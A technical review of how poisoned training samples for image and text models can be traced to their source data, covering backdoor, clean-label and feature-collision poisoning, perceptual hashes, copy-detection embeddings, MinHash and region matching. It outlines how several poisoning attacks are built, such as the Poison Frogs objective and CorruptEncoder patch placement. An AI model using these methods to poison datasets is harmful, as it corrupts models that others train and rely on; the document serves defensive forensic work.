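# Tracing poisoned training samples back to their source data by near-duplicate and similarity matching

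## Poisoned samples and the data they are made from

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. An image classifier learns from a training set, which may hold thousands or millions of images, each with a label such as "dog" or "fish". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. An attacker who alters or adds a few examples can change what the trained model does without modifying it directly. These altered or added examples are called poisoned samples, or poisons.

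Outsiders can often get poisoned samples into training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who leave corrupted files on the web for data-harvesting bots to collect, and others who send samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists a few documented cases. In one, attackers uploaded similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family.

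Research attacks on image models also commonly alter existing images. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, note that typical attacks begin with randomly chosen clean images, which the attacker then modifies. A poison made this way is a near-duplicate of an older image, and an investigator who finds the original can compare the two.

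*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers accuracy on all inputs, and routine accuracy monitoring usually reveals it. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input or a small set of them (the target) and leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to assign the attacker's chosen class to any input that carries a trigger, a pattern such as a small coloured square. The first known backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets (2017), stamped a patch on some training images and changed their labels to the attacker's class.

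Changing labels makes an attack easier to detect, because a picture of a dog labelled "fish" looks wrong to anyone who checks. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering the content of samples and leaving their labels correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators examined 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons. Such attacks are also getting easier to mount. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger comes from a formula, so the attacker doesn't need to train a surrogate model or have access to the victim's data.

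### How a poison descends from existing data

A source, as the word is used here, is any earlier item from which a suspect sample took content. The simplest kind is a base image, to which the attacker adds a small perturbation. In the notation that Han and colleagues use, with $d$ for the perturbation,

$$x_p = x_b + d, \qquad \|d\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $x_b$ is the base image, $x_p$ is the poison, and $d$ holds the change to each colour value of each pixel. The condition on the right limits the size of every entry of $d$ to $\epsilon$. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and Han and colleagues test limits of 8, 16 and 22. With $\epsilon = 8$, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image, each by at most about 3% of the range. The poison therefore stays very close to its base in any direct comparison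 of pixels.

A patch, by contrast, makes a large change in one small area. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) places a black-and-white grid of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of images from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures. The grid overwrites nine of each image's 1,024 pixels, and the rest still match the base image exactly.

In the setting that Han and colleagues study, the poisoned sample replaces its base in the dataset. A search of only the poisoned dataset can therefore find no match even though a base exists. The investigator needs to search a wider collection, such as an earlier release of the dataset or a web crawl.

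Some poisoned images are made from several source images. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) attack a training method that takes two random crops of each image and teaches the model to treat them as alike. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, cuts an object out of one image (the donor), pastes it into an unrelated background image, and adds a trigger beside it. When one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger, the model learns to associate them. Zhang and colleagues work out that this is most likely when the object sits in a corner, the background is about twice as long as the object along one side and equal to it along the other, and the trigger sits in the middle of the remaining space. The rectangle around the pasted object therefore fills roughly half of the poisoned image. Neither the donor nor the background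 need closely resemble the whole image, so a matcher has to compare regions to find both.

A poisoned sample can also be linked to its source by a web address. Many large image datasets are lists of addresses rather than files, and *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US security agencies and their partners, warns that anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can serve new content there. The source is then the earlier version of the same record. The old and new images may have no pixels in common, and only the address and any stored fingerprint of the original file connect them.

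Some poisoned samples have no source that a search could find. Souri and colleagues use a diffusion model to generate base images that are already close to being effective poisons, then perturb them in the usual way, so only the attacker has the bases. In *Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024), the language model GPT-4 writes prompts and the image generator Midjourney turns them into 400 poisoned images, without any base images. Attackers can also take new photographs. NIST describes an attack on face recognition whose triggers were physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. Failing to find a source is therefore only weak evidence that a sample is clean.

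### The feature-collision objective

What a search returns also depends on what it compares, and an early clean-label attack shows this well. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to mistake one particular image, the target $t$, for a member of another class. They took a base image $b$ from that other class and computed the poison $p$ as

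$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2 .$$

The function $f$ turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items lie close together. Shafahi and colleagues take it from the last layer before the network's final decision. The first term is the squared distance between the embeddings of the poison and the target. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base in raw pixels, weighted by $\beta$. Minimising the sum gives an image that looks like the base to a person but has an embedding close to the target's. The person correctly labels it as the base's class. Training then pushes the model to assign that region of embedding space, including the target, to the base's class.

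The computation starts from the base image and alternates two steps. The first changes the image slightly to bring its embedding closer to the target's. The second takes a weighted average of the result and the base image, which moves the pixels back toward the base.

In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network to tell dogs from fish. The attack succeeded with a single poisoned sample in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. It worked just as often when they changed each colour value by at most 2 out of 255.

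Their illustrations include five poisons made from the same photograph of a dog, each aimed at a different fish. All five look the same as the original photograph. A pixel search would match them all to that photograph, but a search using embeddings from the same network could match them to five different fish. This is because the procedure could stop once a poison's embedding was within 3 units of its target's, and 3 was the smallest distance between any two training images. Someone who saw only the fish might think the matcher had made a mistake, but seeing both results gives a good clue to the attack, since few ordinary edits to a picture of a dog would move its embedding so close to that of a fish.

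The clue works only if the target is in the collection, and Shafahi and colleagues took both targets and bases from the test set, outside the training data. It also depends on the network. Goldblum and colleagues report that feature-collision attacks are brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings, which suggests that the collision often fails to carry over from one network to another. Retraining can also undo the collision. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of a network learn, a single poison moved back among the images of its base class, and the attack failed.

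To get around that, they made 50 poisons from 50 different bases and blended a faint copy of the target into each one. At 30% opacity, a base pixel value of 100 and a target pixel value of 200 give 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. The target contributes to the poison's pixels, so it also counts as a source. With 50 poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes.

Later attacks weaken the link between a single poison and its target. Bullseye Polytope arranges a group of poisons so that the average of their embeddings falls on the target's embedding, so no single poison has to be the target's nearest neighbour. Gradient matching replaces feature collision with perturbations chosen so that training on the poisons changes the model in the same direction as training it to misclassify the target. Against these attacks, searching for a poison's base is more dependable than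 searching for its target.

### Three separate questions

An investigator with a suspect sample may want to know whether it is poisoned, what it was made from, or whether it caused a particular failure of a model. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A news photograph that a website has cropped and recompressed has a source, but that does not make it poisoned. The Midjourney images used in the Stable Diffusion attack were poisoned even though they had no source. The single poison in the fully retrained network was made from a known base for a hostile purpose, but it did not cause a failure.

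Image provenance analysis is the research field concerned with finding the origins of images. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018) defines the task as retrieving the original images whose content appears in a query image, along with the sequence of transformations that produced the query image. Its stated uses are fact-checking and verifying authorship, and the definition does not refer to intent. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) extends such searches to ten million images.

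Work on causes starts from the other end. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, begin with an attack that has already succeeded and trace it back to the training samples responsible. What counts as responsible needs a definition, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give one in terms of a counterfactual. The influence of training example $k$ on a model's behaviour $B$ for an input $q$ is

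$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_D)\big],$$

where $\theta_D$ is the model as trained and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ is the model that would have resulted had someone removed example $k$ or changed its weight. Resemblance between $k$ and $q$ is something else. Li and colleagues show that a similarity score equals influence only for an artificial kind of update, a single step on a simple linear model that ignores the example's label. In their experiments, similarity scores could obscure the training examples that mattered for a specific behaviour. A matcher that finds a near-duplicate of a misclassified input has found a lead, and only a test on the model can show that the duplicate did the damage.

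Knowing the source still helps an investigator check for poisoning. Subtracting the base from the poison recovers the perturbation $d$ exactly, provided the investigator has the same version of the base and nobody has re-encoded the poison since. In a patch attack, this difference is the trigger. But in the hidden-trigger backdoors that Souri and colleagues study, the trigger appears in no poisoned training image, so subtraction reveals only the perturbation. Adding a logo or compressing an image as a JPEG also leaves a difference, so the investigator has to work out what caused it.

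Comparing a poisoned sample's label with its source's label can also reveal the poisoning. In the backdoor test in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, every poisoned image is labeled as the class after its source image's class, so the two labels differ. This check doesn't detect clean-label attacks, because the labels match.

Tracing a poison to its source may help most by revealing other samples made the same way. The attack by Zhang and colleagues needs only three reference images and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In a dataset of 100,000 images, that would be 500 poisons, with each pasted object appearing about 167 times, so identifying one donor could lead to many of them. The 50 blended poisons of Shafahi and colleagues each have a different base but share a target. Han and colleagues don't use source data, and instead compare the rest of the training data with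 a few examples that an expert has already verified, as few as two of which are poisons.

### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Three measures describe how well any of these searches works. Precision is the share of flagged items that the search was right to flag. Recall is the share it flagged of all the items it should have flagged. The false positive rate is the share it flagged of all the items it should have left alone.

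Take an invented dataset of 10,000 images. Of these, 1,000 are altered copies of older images, and 100 of the copies are poisons; there are no other poisons. A matcher links 800 images to a source. It is right about 760 of them, including 80 of the poisons, and the other 40 are false matches. The scores depend on which question the matcher is supposed to answer:

| | Is it a copy? | Is it poisoned? |
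|---|---|---|
| Precision | 760 / 800 = 95% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| Recall | 760 / 1,000 = 76% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 40 / 9,000 = 0.4% | 720 / 9,900 = 7.3% |

Both columns describe the same matcher. Its precision as a detector of poison is low because it also correctly matched 680 harmless copies, images whose alterations are not attacks.

Published figures can be hard to compare because papers use terms differently. Han and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of removed images that were clean, which is one minus precision. If a defender deleted all 800 linked images in the example, the rate would be 90% by their definition and 7.3% by the usual one.

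## Matching whole samples with hashes and embeddings

To look for the source of a suspect image, an investigator needs a collection of older images and a way to score how similar two images are. The search scores the suspect image against the collection, sorts the results and usually drops those below a threshold. A person can then check the ranked list of possible sources.

*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) arranges image similarity in nested levels. At the strictest level, two files are identical bit for bit. Successively looser levels add copies with barely visible differences, edited copies of one source image, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same kind of object. A poison made by slightly perturbing a base image is a copy with barely visible differences, and one made by adding a patch is an edited copy. Two separate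 photographs of one dog are only pictures of the same object, since neither was made from the other.

### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, and any change to the file gives a very different code. *Deep Learning-based Dual Watermarking for Image Copyright Protection and Authentication* (2025) calls this a strong avalanche effect. Raising one colour value of one pixel from 120 to 121 has this effect, and so does resaving the image as a JPEG. The codes of a poison and its base therefore look as unrelated as those of any two files.

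This makes cryptographic hashes useless for finding a base, but they can still rule samples out. If the investigator has a trusted earlier release of the dataset, any file whose hash matches that of its older version is unchanged. The investigator can set those files aside and search for sources only among the rest.

A perceptual hash is a short code designed to change little when someone resizes or re-encodes an image. The most common kind uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine checks. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, compute it as follows:

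1. Convert the image to greyscale and resize it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply the DCT, which gives 1,024 coefficients, one for the strength of each wave pattern.
3. Keep the 64 coefficients that belong to the broadest patterns.
4. Find the median of these 64 and write a 1 for each coefficient above it and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 64-bit code. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions where they differ, so 10110010 and 10010011 are at distance 2. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated images would differ in about 32 of the 64 positions.

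A typical poison perturbation changes each pixel by a few levels, often upward in one pixel and downward in the next. Shrinking a large image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of this change, and step 3 removes most of the rest by discarding fine patterns. Images that are already 32 by 32 pixels aren't shrunk, so only step 3 helps. Resistance to noise also depends on the design of the hash. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports a benchmark in which Meta's 256-bit hash PDQ ranked the original first for every noisy copy, while the image code in the ISO standard ISCC did so for about half.

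Geometric changes do far more damage, because each DCT coefficient measures a pattern across the whole frame and moving the content changes nearly all of them. Cropping an image to 70% of each side made PDQ fail completely. Flips and quarter turns are easier to handle, because the investigator can hash the suspect image in all eight orientations and keep the closest match.

Studies differ on how well hashes tolerate colour changes. Aubin and colleagues list colour shifts among the changes that disrupt the DCT hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that hashes almost always ranked the original first after changes of brightness, contrast or saturation. These findings can both be right, because an original can be the nearest image in the collection and still fall outside a strict distance cutoff.

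Perceptual hashes produce false matches because they discard detail. Aubin and colleagues show groups of images whose codes differ by a single bit even though the images share only a rough layout, such as horizontal stripes or a product centred on a white background. A 64-bit code also allows only 65 possible distances, so the cutoff can move only in coarse steps. At the strictest false-match rate that Kazempourradi and colleagues set, no cutoff was usable, because even requiring identical 64-bit codes allowed too many false matches.

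A cautious cutoff can miss duplicates, as a hand check of medical scans in *Dataset Collections* (2026) shows. The search used a longer hash and a cutoff distance of 100, and people labelled 5,000 pairs, each made up of an image and its nearest candidate. Of the pairs below the cutoff, 99% were true duplicates, but so were 24% of those above it, which the search had missed. Many of the missed copies had been cropped or had their brightness range clipped. Most were not far above the cutoff, so an investigator who can review more candidates should set it higher than someone who deletes matches automatically.

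### Embeddings trained on edited copies

A neural network can learn to ignore crops and rotations if its training includes them. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents a widely used network of this kind, SSCD (self-supervised copy detection). It turns an image into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. The score for two images is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

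The training needs no labels, because the program makes its own copies. It takes 4,096 images at a time and edits each one at random in two different ways. The edits include crops, flips, blurring, colour changes, rotation, JPEG compression, and added text and emoji. A few of the edited images mix two pictures, either by blending them or by moving a rectangle from one into the other. For two versions $i$ and $j$ of the same unmixed image, the network tries to reduce

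$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(z_i, z_j)}{\tau},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of version $i$ and $\tau$ is a constant that Pizzi and colleagues set to 0.05. The sum covers every other edited image in the batch. The loss is small when $i$ is much closer to its fellow copy than to anything else.

Suppose the only other image is a lookalike. With a similarity of 0.8 to the copy and 0.7 to the lookalike, the scaled scores are 16 and 14 and the loss is about 0.13. If the lookalike's similarity drops to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.002. Below that similarity, this term has almost no effect, although 0.5 may still be uncomfortably high in a collection of millions.

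Pizzi and colleagues therefore add a second term, which spreads the embeddings out:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Big( \min_{j} \|z_i - z_j\| \Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of embeddings, and $j$ runs only over versions of other source images. The second term separates lookalikes by pushing each embedding away from the nearest one that is not a copy, while the first term keeps copies together. The slope of $-\log x$ is $-1/x$, so a neighbour at distance 0.1 gets ten times the push of a neighbour at distance 1.

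As Pizzi and colleagues gave the spreading term more weight, copy detection improved but the network became worse at classifying images. They chose a weight of 30. Above 40, training became unstable and tended to produce evenly spread embeddings that no longer placed copies near each other.

The loss of classification accuracy shows how this kind of embedding differs from one that groups images by meaning. CLIP, for example, is a network trained to match images with their captions. Photographs of two different retrievers on grass fit the same caption, so CLIP's training draws them together, while SSCD's training pushes them apart. A CLIP search can still rank the right source first, but it is hard to tell that source from a lookalike when the collection might not contain the source. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, a version of CLIP ranked the original first for 86% of edited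 images, but only 36% also passed a strict threshold. SSCD ranked the original first for 93%, and 71% also passed.

Even with SSCD, a given similarity is weaker evidence for an image like a photograph of a shoe on a white background, which resembles thousands of other pictures. Pizzi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a multiple of the suspect image's average similarity to its near neighbours in a background collection of unrelated images. With a multiplier of 1, a similarity of 0.78 falls to 0.18 if the background average is 0.60, and to 0.58 if the average is 0.20. The correction improved their results throughout, but they warn that it can hide true matches for images that resemble the background collection.

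SSCD is largely insensitive to text inside an image. Aubin and colleagues found two bar charts with the same template but different data that had an SSCD similarity of 0.92. The charts' DCT hashes differed in 20 bits, so the cruder method separated them correctly. SSCD can also match different photographs of the same landmark as copies. Like any single embedding of a whole image, it often misses copied content that fills only a small part of a larger picture.

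An attacker can also target the matcher. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that changed images imperceptibly to escape Apple's NeuralHash or to force a match with another image. The feature-collision poisons of Shafahi and colleagues target the victim's network, so a separate network such as SSCD should usually still place them near their base images, unless the attacker has targeted that network too. It makes sense to search with more than one method. Douze and colleagues describe a production system at Facebook that does this, using both conventional hashes and learned embeddings.

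### Searching a large collection

The simplest search compares the suspect's embedding with every embedding in the collection, so it always finds the nearest one. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a search over a million images with SSCD takes 252 milliseconds. At that rate, checking one suspect against a billion images would take about four minutes, which is manageable, but screening a million training images against a million older ones would take 70 hours. An approximate index cut the time per search to 0.38 milliseconds, or about six minutes for all million training images.

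The index is this fast because each search covers only part of the collection. Before any search, a clustering program divides the embeddings into cells, each with a central point. A search then checks only the cells whose centres are closest to the suspect. The index also stores each embedding in compressed form. One method, product quantization, splits the 512 numbers into 8 pieces of 64 and replaces each piece with the number of the nearest of 256 standard patterns. That number fits in one byte, so each embedding takes up 8 bytes instead of 2,048, and a billion of them take up 8 gigabytes instead of about 2 terabytes.

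The search can miss a true source at either stage. If an edit moves the suspect's embedding across a cell border, the search opens the wrong cell and misses the source. If this happens with probability $p_f$ when the search opens one cell, recall is at most $1 - p_f$, however loose the threshold. Such crossings are hard to avoid because embeddings with hundreds of dimensions tend to lie close to cell borders.

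Compression distorts the distances inside the right cell. Let $u$ be the suspect's embedding minus the source's, which is the shift that the edit caused. Let $e$ be the source's embedding minus its compressed form. The index compares the suspect with the compressed form, so the squared distance that it measures is

$$\|u + e\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|e\|^2 + 2\,u^{\top}e.$$

The first term on the right is the squared distance the investigator wants. The second is the compression error, and Fernandez and colleagues expect the third to average out to roughly zero. If the edit contributes 0.1 and compression contributes 0.2, the index returns about 0.3 on average. The source's distance may then exceed a threshold chosen for exact distances, or the source may rank below an unrelated image whose compressed form happens to be closer.

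Fernandez and colleagues measured the combined loss under deliberately harsh settings, with 4,096 cells, one of them open per search, and 8 bytes per image. Averaged over their set of edits, the share of searches that returned the true source first fell from 99% to 45%. The source still came first every time for unaltered copies, but only 72% of the time for JPEG copies and 14% for cropped copies. Opening 16 cells raised the average to 79%. An index with 512 cells, 32 of them open, and 32 bytes per image reached 92% and took 1.9 milliseconds per search. They propose altering images slightly before publication so that they sit nearer the middle of a cell, but this cannot help an investigator whose images are already in circulation.

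The number of neighbours, $k$, and the similarity threshold determine which matches the index returns. Aubin and colleagues, for example, retrieved 64 neighbours per image and accepted those with an SSCD similarity of at least 0.75. If $k$ is too small, copies of a popular photograph can fill the list and crowd out the version that the attacker started from. A larger $k$ also lets the investigator recalculate the similarities from the full embeddings and sort the list again. This corrects errors caused by compression, but it can't recover a source in a cell that the search skipped.

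The threshold matters more when screening a whole dataset than when tracing one suspect image. With one suspect, a good ranking is enough, because an investigator can check the candidates in order. Screening requires scores that are comparable across images, because most images will have no source in the collection and the search returns a nearest neighbour for them anyway. Douze and colleagues say that large systems can act only on high-confidence matches, so their recall is low.

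### Shingles and MinHash for text

For text, the usual methods count shared phrases. A shingle is a short run of consecutive words or characters. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of web pages, it is any three words in a row. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of shingles in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together. "The river bank closed early on Friday afternoon" has six shingles. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" replaces two of them, so the two sentences share four shingles out of eight and $J = 0.5$. Long documents are much less sensitive. Inserting one trigger word in the middle of a 500-word text with no repeated phrases leaves 496 shared shingles out of 501, so $J$ is about 0.99.

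Calculating $J$ for every pair in a large corpus would take too long. MinHash, which Broder introduced in 1997, estimates $J$ from short signatures. A hash function gives every shingle a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, and the 100 minimums form the document's signature. For each function, the shingle with the smallest number is equally likely to be any shingle in the union of the two sets, and the two documents have the same minimum exactly when both contain that shingle. The probability that their minimums match is therefore $J$. The fraction of the 100 minimums that match estimates $J$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{J(1-J)/100}$, or 0.04 when $J = 0.8$.

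Comparing all pairs of signatures would still be slow, so the program divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers. Two documents become candidates if they agree on every number in at least one band. Agreement throughout a given band has probability $J^r$. The chance that all $b$ bands fail is $(1-J^r)^b$, so the chance of becoming a candidate is

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

With $r = 5$ and $b = 20$, the bands use all 100 numbers. At $J = 0.8$, a single band matches with probability $0.8^5 = 0.328$. The probability that none of the 20 match is $0.672^{20}$, about 0.0004, so $P$ is about 0.9996. At $J = 0.3$, each band matches with probability 0.0024, and $P$ is about 0.05. Close copies therefore almost always become candidates, and most unrelated documents never need a direct comparison.

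*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) instead uses 14 bands of 8 numbers. By the same formula, a pair at $J = 0.3$ has less than one chance in a thousand of becoming a candidate, but a pair at $J = 0.8$ has only a 92% chance. That may be acceptable for removing near-duplicates from a corpus, but when tracing a suspect document, it means missing about one in thirteen sources at that level of similarity.

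A further check can remove false candidates. *SomaliWeb v1* keeps a pair only if its exact Jaccard similarity is at least 0.80. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets a cutoff of 0.95 for training samples, using seven-character shingles, and notes that such a check cannot recover a near-duplicate that the candidate search missed.

The band values can also be kept as a lasting index. *PUFFER* (2026) stores them in sorted lists, each tagged with its source dataset, and adds new lists as the corpus grows. An investigator could look up a suspect document in such an index to find which earlier dataset held a similar text.

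Shingles record wording, so a paraphrase or a translation can score close to zero. A short text inside a long one also scores low. If an attacker copies a 50-word passage whole into a 1,000-word document, the two share 48 shingles out of 998 and $J$ is about 0.05. Dividing by the number of shingles in the shorter text instead would give 1. Two texts can also match when neither drew on the other, as with the encyclopedia articles built from the same template that *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) uses MinHash to find.

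### Alterations and errors by method

The image rows below draw mainly on Kazempourradi and colleagues, Pizzi and colleagues, and Aubin and colleagues. These rows cover ordinary edits by people or programs that were not trying to evade the matcher.

| Method | Alterations it usually survives | Alterations that defeat it | Typical false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | None | Any change to the file, including saving it again | Practically none |
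| DCT perceptual hash | Compression, resizing, small overlays, most brightness changes | Crops and rotations; flips, unless the search tries every orientation | Unrelated images with the same rough layout |
| SSCD embedding | Compression, resizing, colour changes, flips, rotations, most crops, added text | Shrinking the image into a small part of a larger one | Templates with different text; separate photographs of one scene |
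| CLIP and similar embeddings | Compression, resizing, colour changes, most crops | Shrinking the image into a small part of a larger one | Different pictures of similar subjects, unless the threshold is strict enough to lose many true sources |
| MinHash on shingles | A few changed or inserted words in a long text | Paraphrase, translation, copying a short text into a long one | Documents that share a template or standard wording |

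## Searching image regions and reconstructing the edit

If an attacker pastes a 32 by 32 pixel patch into a 224 by 224 photograph, the patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. A whole-image search will usually find the original photograph, called the base, because the other 98% hasn't changed. It will usually miss the donor, the image that supplied the patch. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018) notes that ordinary image retrieval tends to return the base but rank small donors low or leave them out. To find the donor, a program has to compare parts of images.

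### Crops, keypoints and tiles

The simplest region search cuts both images into crops by a fixed rule, compares every crop of one with every crop of the other, and keeps the highest score. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 regions from the suspect image and 10 from each older image, including the whole image in each count, which makes 260 comparisons per pair. Both images need cropping because the copied content may also be a small part of the older image, such as one face in a group photograph.

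The amount of computation depends on how the crops are compared. With embeddings, the network processes each crop once, and the 260 comparisons are quick multiplications. Lu and colleagues also use a matcher, a network that takes in two images together and estimates the probability that one copies the other. It has to run separately on every pair of crops, so checking one suspect against a million older images would take 260 million runs. They therefore use crop embeddings to pick at most 780 candidates per suspect, which cuts the number of runs to about 200,000. If this step leaves out a donor, the matcher can't find it. Comparing crops finds more copies, but each extra pair of regions adds another chance of a false match.

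Keypoint matching does not depend on the fixed borders of crops. A keypoint is a small distinctive spot, such as a corner or a blob, that a detector can find again after the image is resized or rotated. The 2018 study uses SURF, which describes the surroundings of each keypoint with 64 numbers. For each keypoint in one image, the program finds the closest description in the other, and drops the keypoint if the second-best match is almost as close as the best. Wrong matches still get through because features such as window corners can look alike, so the program also checks that the matches agree geometrically.

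Any two matches determine a scale, a rotation and a shift. Suppose keypoints at (10, 10) and (50, 10) in a possible donor match keypoints at (110, 60) and (130, 60) in the suspect. The distance between them has shrunk from 40 pixels to 20 and the direction is the same, so the copy would be half size, unrotated and shifted by (105, 55). A third keypoint at (30, 50) should then appear at (120, 80). The program keeps the third match if it is there and drops it if it is somewhere else, such as (30, 200). Unrelated images seldom produce many matches that agree on one transformation, although two photographs of the same printed logo can.

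SURF finds most of its keypoints in sharp detail and few in smooth areas such as skin. The 2018 study therefore takes the 2,500 strongest keypoints in each image and adds 2,500 weaker ones that don't overlap those already chosen. If all 5,000 were evenly spread, a region covering 2% of the image would get about 100. At 5,000 keypoints per image, an index of a million images holds about five billion descriptions. The method can't find very small triggers, such as a 3-by-3-pixel grid in a CIFAR-10 image, because they contain almost no detail for a detector to describe.

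A third kind of region search uses vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into small square tiles and compute an embedding for each. (The literature calls the tiles patches.) With 16-pixel tiles, a 224 by 224 image has 196 of them, and a pasted patch of 32 by 32 pixels fills four if it lines up with the grid. Lu and colleagues train such a network to match the tiles of a copy to those of its original. Their program makes the copies and records where each pixel went, so it can calculate how much any two tiles overlap. If a tile in the copy takes 48% of its pixels from one original tile and 20%, 20% and 12% from three others, the network learns to divide its similarity in roughly those proportions. For the version that produces embeddings, they cube the proportions and rescale them to add up to 1, which concentrates the match on the best tile by raising its share from 48%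 to 86%.

Tiles from general-purpose models match less reliably. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut 628 crops from 157 photographs, with each crop covering about a tenth of its photograph. They resized crop and photograph to the same dimensions and matched every tile of the crop to the most similar tile of the photograph. Across three differently trained versions of a mid-sized model, between 24.8% and 40.8% of tiles matched a tile inside the right area, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The test was easier than a real search because they compared each crop only with the photograph it came from.

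A geometric check can use such unreliable matches. In the test by Weng and colleagues, each matched tile votes for the position of the crop's top-left corner, and the program picks the position with the most votes within one and a half tiles. Correct votes fall close together, while wrong ones usually scatter. Weng and colleagues warn that wrong votes can also cluster. Their program was also given the crop's true size, which an investigator would have to estimate.

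The table compares resource requirements, assuming four bytes per number and no compression or index. The tile row uses embeddings of 768 numbers, the usual length for a mid-sized vision transformer.

| What the search compares | Storage per older image | Comparisons per pair of images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, with SSCD | 2 KB | 1 |
| 26 crops with 10 crops, with SSCD | 20 KB | 260 |
| 5,000 SURF keypoints in each image | 1.3 MB | 25 million |
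| 196 tiles in each image | 0.6 MB | 38,416 |

An index avoids most of these comparisons, but because of the storage it needs, many systems use keypoints or tiles only to check a short list of candidates. This works well for confirming the base image, but badly for donor images if the list came from a whole-image search.

### Building a graph of related images

Image provenance analysis first retrieves the images related to a suspect image, then builds a graph with an arrow from each image to those made from it. For a photograph with a pasted patch, the ideal graph has two arrows pointing to the suspect, one from the base photograph and one from the donor image that the patch came from.

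In the 2018 study, each of the suspect's keypoints retrieves its nearest neighbours from the index, and each neighbour counts as a vote for the image it came from. The keypoints inside a small patch can give a donor many votes, while votes from chance matches are spread over many images. The program then sets aside the near-duplicates of the suspect and searches again with the other images it found. This second round can find the donor's own sources, which may share nothing with the suspect.

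The study tested retrieval with 65 suspect images whose relatives were mixed in with more than a million other images. With 2,000 keypoints per image, the first 50 results included 71% of the relatives on average. This rose to 88% with 5,000 keypoints, and to 91% with the spread-out keypoints and repeated searches. Repeating the searches took four times as long. These figures combine bases, donors and other relatives, so recall for small donors alone could be much lower.

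To build the graph, the program links images that share many geometrically consistent matches. It then has to decide which image in each pair came first. If it gets this wrong, an investigator may take the clean original for the altered copy. The 2018 method warps image A onto image B, adjusts A's colours to match B's, and computes the mutual information of the overlapping regions:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} .$$

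Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of positions where one region has the pixel value $x$ and the other has $y$, while $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares for each region separately. The result is high when the pixel values in one region predict those at the same positions in the other well. The program then repeats the calculation with B warped onto A. If the first result is higher, the program takes A to be the original.

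Mutual information is the same in both directions for any fixed pair of regions, so all the evidence about direction comes from the warping and recolouring. This is reasonable for an edit that loses detail, since shrinking an original can reproduce a small copy but enlarging the copy can't restore the original. An easily reversed edit, such as a small change in brightness, gives little evidence of direction.

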